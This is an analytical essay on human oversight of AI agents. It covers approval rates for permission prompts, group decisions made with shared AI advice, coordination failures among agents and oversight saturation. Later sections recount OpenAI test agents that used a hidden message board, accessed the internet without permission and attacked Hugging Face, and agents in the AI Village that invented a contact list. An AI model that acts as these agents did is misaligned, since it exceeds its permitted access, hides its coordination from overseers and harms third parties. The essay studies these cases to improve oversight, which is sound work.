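Fatigue is only one possible cause of the fall from 17% to 5%. By the fiftieth prompt, testers had learned to expect harmless prompts, and they had work to finish. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because even early on, five out of six testers approved the dangerous command. Testers given a rest after 20 prompts would still approve most dangerous commands.

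The incentive calculation may explain part of that low starting point. The testers were not working on their own code or on a real project, so a destructive command could do them almost no harm, while reading each prompt slowed them down. Developers with their own files at risk might do better. But people who know they are being assessed might also take more care than usual.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the figures to support replacing most permission prompts in its own product with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The study was large enough that the low catch rate is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much less certain that the rate applies to ordinary work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and these are also the changes for which the calculation most clearly supports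 a check.

The company also has data on ordinary use, but these measure how often users approve permission prompts, which is 97% of the time. That is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Similarly, if a claims system is wrong 0.5% of the time, a reviewer who catches every error approves 99.5% of its proposals, and one who reads nothing approves 100%. Telling these reviewers apart requires evidence beyond their approval rates.

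Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking before it ran shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. People who do this have evidently decided that the prompts aren't worth answering, and they could decide that without being tired of checking.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. The two figures don't measure the same kind of checking, because a user may reject a plan that contains no error just to have something done differently. But they do suggest that people have not become passive in general. Plans come up far less often than commands, and they concern decisions the user understands, while commands are often hard to interpret. Rejecting a plan can also prevent an hour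 of wasted work, whereas stopping a single command seldom changes anything.

### Where experienced users put their attention

Checking fewer steps might be an improvement if people save their effort for where it is most useful. A study that Anthropic published in February 2026, based on millions of interactions with its agents, offers some evidence for this. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

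If users were simply growing complacent, they would approve more actions automatically and interrupt less. In Anthropic's interpretation, new users approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. Experienced users may have learned where the agent tends to fail, as players in the assembly-line game learned when to distrust Marvin.

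However, part of the rise in interruptions comes from users no longer approving each command. Users who see a command before it runs can refuse it at the prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption, while those who have turned the prompts off can stop the agent only by interrupting it. People also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. They cited missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, while in 17% the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group among the experienced users.

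The same study's figures for agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models are harder to reconcile with the idea that people are directing their attention better. Some form of human oversight covered 87% of the agents' actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If people were focusing on where mistakes matter most, one would expect more oversight of the complex tasks, unless the simple ones were also riskier. The more likely reason is that a complex task involves too many actions for anyone to approve them all. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest.

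These figures record what people approved and when they stepped in, but not the harmful actions they let through. A developer who interrupts 9% of turns might be catching most of the agent's serious mistakes or hardly any. To find out, her firm would have to plant known errors in the agent's work and see how many she stops.

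## Discussing a decision when everyone consults the same AI

When one reviewer misses a mistake, a colleague may catch it. The assessor took awkward floors to the Thursday meeting because somebody there might know about the joints, read the stain differently or disagree with her for a reason she hadn't considered. Groups can do better than their members would alone when they pool information that only one person holds, when their independent errors cancel out, and when a dissenter makes the others look again. An AI system that everyone consults can weaken all three effects, but some ways of using AI strengthen them.

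### What only one person knows

Suppose three managers at the insurer are choosing between two repair firms, A and B. All three know the same four merits of firm A, such as its prices and response times, because these are in the shared files. Each also knows two merits of firm B that neither colleague knows. One, for instance, has seen firm B's fitters look behind the kitchen units before starting work. If every merit counts equally, each manager alone prefers firm A, knowing four merits of A and only two of B. But together they know six merits of B, which makes it the better choice.

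A vote would not reveal this, because all three would choose firm A. Researchers call this kind of problem a hidden profile, and groups have often failed to solve such problems since the psychologists Stasser and Titus began testing them in the 1980s. As Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues explain in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2026), people mention facts the whole group knows more often than facts only they know. They also tend to share whatever supports the option they already prefer.

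This is partly due to chance. Suppose each manager mentions any given fact she knows half the time. A merit of firm A comes up 87.5% of the time because any of the three can mention it, while a merit of firm B, which only one manager knows, comes up 50% of the time. On average, each manager therefore learns two of the four merits of firm B that only her colleagues knew. With the two she already knew, she now knows four merits of firm B, the same number as for firm A.

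Now suppose the managers read an AI briefing that fairly summarises the shared files, listing four merits for firm A and none for the other firm. Each manager still knows her own two facts, but she may assume that a system that has read everything would have included them if they mattered. Consulting the AI separately doesn't help either. If each manager adds only her own two facts, each gets advice based on four merits for firm A and two for the other firm, and all three arrive at the meeting supporting firm A. If they first put their facts into one document, the same system could compare four merits with six.

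Information can also be lost after a meeting. Hill describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing and an executive who approves the recommendation. Nobody makes an obvious mistake, but an assumption or an objection can be left out. Hill offers this as theory, without data on how often it happens, and accepts that the problem is older than AI. But AI lets people produce summaries of summaries faster and in greater numbers.

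### Errors that cancel

Even people who have the same information can help one another if they make different mistakes. Suppose five assessors each judge whether a stain came from a burst pipe. Each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

(10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²) + (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 84%

The insurer then gives them an AI system that is right 80% of the time, which is better than any of them. If all five follow it, each assessor's accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but the group's accuracy falls by four points, to 80%.

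| How the group decides | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Five independent votes | 84% |
| Each assessor adopts the AI's answer half the time, then they vote | 83% |
| Everyone follows the AI | 80% |
| Five independent votes, and the AI's answer stands unless at least four assessors disagree with it | 88% |

The last arrangement gives the AI more weight than any one assessor but lets the assessors outvote it if enough of them disagree. It does better than the assessors or the AI alone because it uses six separate judgements. This assumes that the AI's mistakes are also unrelated to the assessors'.

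Protecting independence is not always worthwhile. If the AI were right 90% of the time, following it would be better than the vote of five, although the last arrangement would be right more often, at about 93%. Real assessors also share training, photographs and habits, so their five votes are worth less than five independent ones. An office can check how independent its assessors are by using closed claims that each assessor judged alone. If two assessors are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 9% of claims. If both are wrong on nearly 30%, they are making the same mistakes, and the office would lose little independence by having them consult the same AI.

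A second AI product may not provide independent advice. Hill points out that different systems can reuse the same data or start from the same framing of the problem.

### Asking ChatGPT or asking colleagues

In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) compared advice from peers with advice from ChatGPT. Nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead, then either discussed the question with peers or consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to peers became more conservative, and their forecasts improved.

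Parra-Moyano and colleagues explain the result partly by ChatGPT's reliance on past trends, which for Nvidia had been strongly upward. They also suggest that executives deferred to ChatGPT as an authority, that it lacks the caution people feel about a price that may fall, and that group dynamics restrained the peers' forecasts. Nvidia's share price is public, so the peers probably helped more by confronting one another with different forecasts than by revealing hidden facts. If everyone asks ChatGPT and becomes more optimistic, averaging their forecasts won't remove the optimism.

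The accuracy result is the least secure finding, because the experiment covered one stock over one month. If Nvidia's shares had jumped that month, the optimists' forecasts might have been more accurate. The changes in optimism and confidence don't depend on the later price in the same way, but conservative forecasts aren't always better. AI can also forecast better than people, as it did in a contest described in the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, though the researcher Csaszar stresses that this was one specific setting.

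### An AI in place of a colleague

The best evidence that AI can do part of a colleague's job comes from a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, described in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, staff spent a day online developing ideas for real product problems. The paper's final version covers 791 people, whom the researchers randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

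| | Quality, compared with people alone without AI | Share of proposals rated in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, without AI | 6.3% higher | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 9.6% higher | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 10.2% higher | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a colleague to someone who already had AI barely changed the average quality of proposals, and pairs with AI were not significantly better on average than pairs without it. Pairs with AI were the only group clearly more likely than lone workers without AI to produce a top proposal, although chance could explain their lead over pairs without AI.

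Without AI, commercial staff working alone proposed mostly commercial ideas, and researchers working alone proposed mostly technical ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. GPT-4 apparently supplied some of the general knowledge of marketing or product science that a colleague would otherwise have brought. That kind of knowledge is in books and on websites, unlike the habits of firm B's fitters. The experiment did not test whether AI could replace a colleague who knew something unwritten.

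People with AI were worse at choosing among their own ideas. Everyone wrote five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time and people with AI about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI tends to praise people's ideas where a colleague would object, and that people may find it harder to judge ideas they didn't fully think up themselves. The ideas that AI users chose were still better on average, because AI had improved all five. A pair that used AI to produce ideas and then chose among them without it might get better ideas and also choose better, but the experiment did not test this separately, and some AI users may already have chosen that way.

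The Procter & Gamble staff didn't show the executives' overconfidence either. Those who used AI produced better work than those who worked alone without it, but were about nine percentage points less likely to expect to place in the top 10%. AI therefore doesn't always make people more confident, and the effect may depend on whether they are forecasting a number or inventing a product.

Most of the pairs were strangers who worked together for one day, and the judges rated proposals, not products that had sold. The study used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Procter & Gamble donated to the Harvard institute involved in the study, and several of the company's employees co-wrote the paper.

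### More facts, and sometimes better decisions

AI can also help people to talk to one another. A facilitator organises a discussion, for example by inviting quiet members to speak, without giving an opinion on the decision. Alsobay and colleagues tested whether AI could do this in an experiment with 281 groups of five strangers. Each group had ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event, using text chat. The group's pooled facts favoured one city, but each member's own facts favoured another. Some groups had no help, some saw a reminder to share information, some had a sixth person as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as facilitator, which posted a message at least every 90 seconds. Neither the human facilitators nor GPT-4o had any facts about the cities.

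Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than unaided groups. Neither the reminder nor the human facilitators, who had no special training, made a clear difference. All five members contributed a new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of the unaided groups. The AI probably helped because it asked people directly. On average, 68% of its messages in a discussion addressed a particular member, compared with 25% of the human facilitators'.

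But 23% of the groups with the AI chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unaided groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Failing to share facts was only part of the problem. If the groups had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 60% of the unaided groups and 63% of the groups with the AI would have chosen the best city. Facts about the city that everyone initially preferred were nearly twice as strongly associated with the final choice as facts about the best one. GPT-4o had instructions to keep track of the pros and cons, so a running tally may not be enough if nobody acts on it. The researchers counted every fact equally, though, and a group that cared most about the weather might reasonably have chosen differently.

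*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI facilitator improved decisions in an experiment with 138 groups of three, who were hiring for a university post. The facilitator, based on GPT-5, could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. Whenever someone posted a message, it rated how useful each of these actions would be from 0 to 100, and intervened only if the highest rating was above 70. In some groups everyone saw its messages, and in others each member received them privately. Both versions raised the share of correct decisions from 32.6% to 56.5%.

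The extra information people shared doesn't fully explain this gain. Groups with the shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which was not a significant increase, yet they made just as many correct decisions. A firm that tests a facilitator should therefore measure information sharing and decision quality separately.

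A decision counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Groups with an AI facilitator were also much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may have come from a dissenter joining two colleagues who were already right. The same tendency to agree would do harm when the two colleagues were wrong.

Córdova and colleagues attribute the gain to their facilitator's design, and they may be right, but their task was also easier in some ways. Participants knew how to identify the best candidate and earned a bonus for choosing correctly. They also started with different preferences, whereas everyone in the city groups had facts favouring the same wrong choice. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because there were only 46 groups in each condition. In both experiments, strangers typed to one another about a problem with a right answer.

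### Dissent from a machine

A devil's advocate is meant to stop a group from agreeing too early. The facilitator in the hiring experiment argued for another candidate when people agreed quickly and nobody objected. Most participants saw it do this, but they usually saw summaries too, so the experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed.

In the choice between repair firms, an AI in that role can't name any merit of firm B, because the files contain none. A human dissenter usually has their own reason for disagreeing, which may be the fact the group lacks. The AI's objection can still be useful if it prompts a manager to say that she has seen firm B's fitters at work.

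Constant disagreement can make people less willing to contribute. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into teams of three for analytical, creative and ethical tasks. Some teams included one or two AI agents, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Contrarian agents reduced psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished, and lowered the quality of the discussion, as judged by outside raters. Supportive agents improved the discussion and left psychological safety unchanged.

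That doesn't make a supportive AI the safer choice. The supportive agents used encouraging, consensus-building language, which could make a discussion more pleasant while the group settled on firm A. Unlike an ordinary devil's advocate, the contrarian agents stayed critical throughout, and people didn't know they were machines. People may find an objection easier to bear, or to ignore, when they know it comes from software. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that AI users felt less frustrated and anxious, but it also cautions that some friction between colleagues may lead to better ideas.

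### When everyone has the same idea

AI can improve each person's ideas while reducing the variety of ideas across a firm. Córdova and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski and by Doshi and Hauser, which found that generative AI made individuals more creative but their collective output less diverse.

At Procter & Gamble, the gap in quality between the best and worst of people's five ideas was about the same with AI as without it. This doesn't show that the ideas stayed as varied in content, because ten pairs could each have a good idea and a bad one while all proposing the same product. Commercial and technical staff's proposals were also more alike with AI, which can be read both as each person's work becoming more balanced and as the two professions no longer producing different kinds of ideas.

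Going by the top-10% figures, each pair has a 9.5% chance of producing a top proposal without AI and a 15% chance with it. If ten pairs work independently, the firm's chance of getting at least one top proposal is 63% without AI and 80% with it. But if AI leads all ten pairs to the same idea, the firm's chance falls to 15%. The pairs with AI would need about six distinct ideas among them to match the pairs without it. A manager who reads one proposal at a time would see only that each had improved.

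### Uses that replace discussion and uses that feed it

The same tool can do either, depending on whose knowledge goes into it and what people do with the output.

| Use of AI | Replaces discussion when | Feeds discussion when |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | People read it instead of saying what they know | People add what they know before the AI writes it |
| Recommendation | Everyone adopts it before the meeting | The group weighs it against answers that people gave independently |
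| Ideas | Every team starts from the AI's list | The AI adds to a list that people have already written |
| Facilitation | It hurries the group towards agreement | It asks quiet members for facts |
| Devil's advocate | People leave the objecting to the AI | An objection prompts someone to mention a new fact |
| Summary | It gives only the conclusion | It records who disagreed and why |

Asking people to write down their own answers first, a common precaution, doesn't work by itself. The executives made their own forecasts before consulting ChatGPT, and their revised forecasts were still worse. In the example of the five assessors, the group reached 88% because it counted their original answers. If they had seen the AI's answer and changed their own to match, the count would have contained only one opinion.

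Replacing discussion with AI is sometimes sensible. Procter & Gamble could let one person draft an early product idea with an AI, because the AI has much of the general knowledge a second person would bring and colleagues can still reject the draft later. The insurer has less reason to choose a repair firm this way, because six of the ten facts it needs aren't in any file.

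## Coordinating people and agents who see different things

The three managers choosing a repair firm could pool what they knew because they knew they were making a decision together. Sometimes nobody realises there is a joint decision to discuss. In distributed agency, many people and systems together produce an outcome that none of them chose as a whole. In the flash crash of 2010, for example, no trader planned, and no program was designed, to make share prices plunge. In an office, the outcome might be thousands of dollars in payments that no manager would have approved.

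People have always worked with others who see different things, often successfully. To do this, they need enough shared situation awareness for each person to fit their work to everyone else's. They maintain much of that awareness through habits that no procedure manual describes. Agents don't take part in those habits, so someone has to design a substitute.

### How a ship's crew keeps a common picture

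In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how sailors on a US Navy ship divided the work of finding its position near land. Two of them, one on each side of the ship, sighted landmarks and reported the bearings by telephone. A third wrote the bearings down, and a fourth drew them as lines on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. The crew repeated this every few minutes.

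The navigation team Hutchins studied caught mistakes because its members could see and hear parts of one another's work. Several of them shared a telephone line, so they could hear a colleague report an unlikely bearing or hesitate over a landmark. Sailors also began with the simpler jobs and moved up, so the one plotting bearings on the chart had usually taken them himself and could guess what had gone wrong with a bad one. Hutchins called the part of the work that each person can observe their "horizon of observation".

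The gyrocompass once failed as the ship was entering harbour, and the crew had to correct the bearings by arithmetic. Over several dozen bearings, they developed an efficient way to divide the calculations. Nobody had planned it, and in Hutchins's account the team was using it before any member understood it. Distributed agency can therefore produce good outcomes as well as bad ones. Hutchins had no comparison crew whose members couldn't overhear one another, so he could explain how overlap helps but not measure how many errors it prevents.

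In 2004, Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues asked what a machine would need to be a "team player" in work like this. They argued that people who work together enter into a basic compact, usually unspoken, to support the common goal, keep one another informed, and say if they can't do their part or no longer intend to. Team members also have to be predictable to one another, accept direction, and keep repairing their common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they believe they share. All this takes time and attention, which people have to be willing to give.

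Klein and colleagues doubted that any automation, existing or expected soon, could enter fully into such a compact. Their paper set out ten challenges for researchers and tested none of them. Today's agents can do some of what these challenges require, such as explaining a plan in plain English or taking a new instruction halfway through a job. The challenges are still a useful list of what a firm may lose when an agent takes over a colleague's work.

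### What agents take away

When agents take over work, people see less of how it is done. In the old claims office, an assessor could see a colleague frowning at a photograph, or hear her ring the plumber for the third time. An agent that has tried three ways of reading the same photograph looks no different from one that succeeded at once. The attempts may be logged, but people won't notice them in passing. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the federal industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that when several agents share a job, the reasoning behind one result can be split between them, with no single record containing all of it.

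Coordination also relies on stable intentions. A colleague who agrees on Monday to pass doubtful floors to a reviewer will probably still be doing it on Friday, and will probably mention it if she stops. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, memory and tools, and somebody can change any of these without telling the people who work with it.

Even an agreement between agents may not last. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, give the example of two coding agents that agree to have changes reviewed before merging them. If one is replaced by a new agent with an empty memory, the agreement doesn't bind the newcomer. Their system attaches such rules to the role instead of the agent. In software tasks, newly started agents got 25.4% of the required behaviour right with no inherited rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules, and 41.2% when the software also acted on the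 rules. Software design can therefore provide some stability, but these results come from the system's own developers, and even the best group got less than half of the required behaviour right.

Agents also have no duty to speak up. Liu points out that a reviewing agent reviews because its instructions and permissions call for it, not because it belongs to a profession, so it may pass over a problem that those instructions and permissions don't cover. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, such as when agents withheld information or didn't ask for clarification.

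Designers can make agents ask for some kinds of missing information. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that doesn't mention a departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent fills in the usual answers and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot has to complete a form instead, the booking agent sees that those two fields are empty and sends the request back. This works for gaps that somebody foresaw. The claim form had no box for the plumber's remark about the joints, which reached the insurer because he thought it worth mentioning.

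People neglect this duty too, like the groups that kept useful facts to themselves. But an office that relies on colleagues to report problems needs to know which of them it has replaced with an automated system that reports only the problems it was set up to report.

### A failure that nobody could see

Suppose the claims office has an intake agent that records the cause of each stain. When the plumber's invoice and the photographs conflict, it enters "unclear", and the claim goes to a reviewer. A second agent pays any claim marked "burst pipe", up to $5,000, without approval. Of every 1,000 claims, 600 are marked "burst pipe" and 100 "unclear".

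The intake manager thinks 100 unclear claims is too many. She tells the intake agent to take the cause from the invoice if the invoice gives one. The agent now marks 60 of the 100 as burst pipes, because their invoices mention a failed joint. The payment agent pays all 60, at an average of $4,000. In 25 of them, the photographs show a slow leak that the owner ignored, which the policy excludes. If a reviewer would have refused those 25, the new instruction costs the insurer $100,000.

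| | What they see | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Intake manager | Unclear claims fall from 10% to 4% | The payment agent treats the label as proof |
| Payments manager | Payments rise 10% in a frosty month, all within the limit and correctly labelled | The label no longer means that the documents agree |
| Reviewer | 40 doubtful claims arrive instead of 100 | Where the other 60 went |

The insurer is paying for slow leaks, although nobody decided that it should. Every dashboard looks normal, and the intake manager's looks better than before. Any two of these people could have found the error in a short conversation, but none of them had a reason to start one.

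Departments misled one another in this way long before AI, especially when they worked in different buildings. But the agent applied the new instruction to all 60 claims, whereas a human assessor would have opened some of the photographs anyway and might have asked whether the instruction applied to a floor with rings on it. Her colleagues would have applied it unevenly, which would have limited the damage and perhaps started an argument on Thursday.

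Reid and colleagues, using a claims-handling agent as their example, recommend that agents pass one another structured data instead of free text. That wouldn't have helped here, because the cause was already a structured field and "burst pipe" was a valid entry whose meaning had changed. Two of their other suggestions fit this failure better. One is to record where each piece of information came from, so the entry would read "burst pipe, according to the invoice only". The other is to check the final result against the original task, which here means asking whether the policy covered the damage rather than whether each agent handled its own step correctly.

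### Whether working together brings people and agents closer

*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that open-ended agents undermine the standard account of how teammates come to understand one another better. In that account, teammates compare what they expected with what happened and correct their assumptions, which offers some hope that gaps in their understanding close by themselves. The paper keeps Endsley's three levels of awareness, because a person who works with an agent still has to perceive, understand and anticipate, but it questions whether repeated contact brings teammates' understanding into line.

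They give several reasons why it might do the opposite. An agent can revise its plan faster than a person can follow, so she corrects a version it has already abandoned. Its early steps limit its later ones, so a small misunderstanding at the start can grow. Each intermediate result looks plausible and becomes the basis for the next, so the work can drift far from what she wanted without any single step looking wrong. And if the agent's priorities change, what she learned from earlier corrections may no longer apply.

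Lou and colleagues call one result "oversight decoupling", in which the person and the agent agree about the state of the task, but the person has lost track of how the agent is deciding. In the claims office, everyone agrees that a certain claim is for a burst pipe and that the insurer has paid it. The payments manager is wrong only about how claims get classified as burst pipes.

The article is a commentary and has no data. It considers only one person working with one agent, so extending it to an office with several of each is a guess. An incident that Reid and colleagues retell suggests that the drift is at least possible. In mid-2025, four agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organising an event when one of them invented a contact list of 93 people. Another, told to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name. From then on the agents treated the file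 as proof that the list existed, and more contact entrenched the mistake. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist. But the models are now well out of date, and one case doesn't establish how often this happens.

The evidence on the other side comes from the assembly-line game, where players gradually learned when the AI, called Marvin, was wrong, and lost some of that understanding when an update changed its errors. Marvin followed a fixed rule between updates, so the older theory may hold well enough for an agent that handles the same kind of claim in the same way for months. Lou and colleagues' argument is stronger where the model, the instructions or the agent's memory keeps changing. A firm could find out which situation it is in by asking staff to predict what an agent will do with a sample of cases, then asking again some weeks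 later. If their predictions don't improve, they aren't learning how the agent behaves by working alongside it.

### Oversight saturation

A firm might instead ask people to watch everything the agents do. Reid and colleagues call it oversight saturation when agents act too fast, and in too great a number, for their overseers to keep up. One person can supervise only so many agents, and agents that pass work to one another also generate activity that no person asked for. Reid and colleagues list too much trust in the output, approval fatigue and lost skills as effects, all of which are also known from the review of single systems.

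According to Reid and colleagues, saturation can go on long before any particular failure gets through. The software company that doubled its output is consistent with this, since written human comments became much rarer while its quality measures hardly moved. But the same pattern would appear if the lost comments had been unnecessary, so a firm can't diagnose saturation from good results alone. Reid and colleagues base their framework on other people's studies and don't estimate how many organisations have reached this state.

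Its main remedy is to decide in advance how much work one reviewer can handle. When the work exceeds that limit, the firm must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The limit forces somebody to choose among these options. Without it, reviewers read less, and no manager has to approve the change.

Reid and colleagues treat illegibility as a separate problem. Overseers may read every record and still not understand what happened, because the explanation is spread over many agents and handovers. Adding reviewers helps with saturation but can make illegibility worse. If the insurer had hired a second reviewer for intake and a third for payments, each would have seen only half of the error.

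### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident is relevant here because OpenAI took so long to realise that the agents were its own. The dates come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| 2026 | What people knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
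| 27 June | Responders to an alert linked the message board to a test. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | The leaders responsible for handling incidents were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' messages signified |
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
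| 19 July | A new alert reached OpenAI. Nothing yet connected it with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved |

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says that this went on for two months without anyone realising what the agents were doing. No one understood all of it, but several people knew parts, and the leaders who might have put those parts together did not have them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. One team had seen the message board about six weeks before the attack, and two weeks before the attack responders had traced the board to a test.

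The two companies made the connection by sharing what they had found. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had held part of the answer for days. The claims managers never had the conversation that would have exposed their error, but at OpenAI an alert prompted someone to start one.

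These dates make the failure look more obvious than it was, because anyone reading the table already knows which alerts mattered, while the staff on call had to judge each one as it came. OpenAI says that some early signals could have prompted a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight", but it is describing its own conduct. The incident shows that a company with specialist staff and automatic alerts can have the relevant facts for weeks without knowing what they mean together. These were security tests with some safeguards deliberately switched off, so we can't infer from them how often an ordinary office will lose track of its agents.

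More reading would not easily have solved the problem. Outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research counted over 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. At 20 seconds each, one person would need about 390 hours to read them, or nearly ten working weeks. Ten people could do it in a week, but each would see only a tenth of the material. If two messages together reveal a problem and the messages are divided at random, the chance that both go to the same reader is one in ten, and for three messages it is one in a hundred. So the readers would have to talk to one another and know what was worth mentioning.

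### Who is answerable

When the insurer discovers the $100,000, somebody will ask who is responsible. The intake manager reasonably wanted fewer unclear claims, the payments manager changed nothing, and each agent followed its instructions. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the difficulty of assigning responsibility among government officials in such cases, which he called the problem of many hands. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines add a responsibility gap, because their makers and operators can't predict what the machines will do and so can't fairly be blamed for it.

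Reid and colleagues divide the difficulty into three kinds. In the first, the record is incomplete. In the second, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to find. In the third, which they call diffuse causation, there is no decisive step because the harm came from a combination of reasonable actions. Better records help only with the first two. The insurer's error is close to the third kind. The intake manager's instruction triggered it, but would have been harmless if the payment agent had not relied on the label.

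Reid and colleagues suggest deciding in advance who must explain an error and put it right, for example the owner of a system, so that this duty doesn't depend on finding who was to blame. In the claims office, the owner should be responsible for a claim from first notice to payment, since a manager who owns one stage would have seen only one of the dashboards. The owner also needs the authority to decide what "burst pipe" means in both departments, since otherwise she would be held responsible for an error she couldn't have prevented.

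The wording of an incident report can hide the people involved. "The intake agent misclassified 25 claims" is accurate, but it leaves out the manager who wrote the instruction and whoever let a label trigger a payment. Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is something people attribute to one another, and to machines, when they hold someone to account, rather than a property that a system has more or less of. They warn that companies have an incentive to call their products "agentic" because the word can shift blame from the developer to the software. One can accept this warning without accepting the whole theory, because what an agent can do unsupervised clearly matters to how a firm should control it.

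The accountability gap is often smaller outside the firm than the philosophical debate suggests. A customer or regulator can hold the insurer to account without knowing which agent did what. Axios reports, for example, that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack.

### Whether complete logs are the answer

Defenders of agents can reply that it is much harder to reconstruct how people reached a decision. Nobody records what an assessor thought while looking at a stain or what she said in the corridor, and months later she may not remember. Even the regulator's order on Knight Capital barely covers the staff's reasoning. Agents can leave a record of each message, document and action, and Liu observes that this makes agents' patterns of work unusually visible.

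The Hugging Face investigation partly supports this. For their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they produced a 91-page report. Three outsiders could hardly have learned as much in that time about 1,200 people who had kept no records. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the week of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the earlier warnings.

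They also judged manual analysis of the logs "completely infeasible" in the time they had, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They noticed no lies in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected any. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the reasoning of the agents it was examining. An investigator who depends on such a summary is in much the same position as the reviewer who sees only "water damage, kitchen".

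Logs are more useful for investigating a suspected problem than for noticing a new one. An auditor at the insurer could find the 60 relabelled claims in minutes by searching for burst-pipe claims whose photographs suggest a slow leak, but she would first have to suspect that the label's meaning had changed. Running that search every week would catch this error if it happened again, but the next error will probably involve a different field.

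## Challenging the system and taking over from it

An auditor who suspects that "burst pipe" has changed meaning still has to convince the managers that the system is wrong. If they switch off the payment agent, somebody has to settle the claims by hand. Staff may need to challenge the system or take over its work only once in several years. In the meantime, they can lose the habit of objecting and forget how to settle claims, without any change in the daily figures.

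### Accused by the accounts

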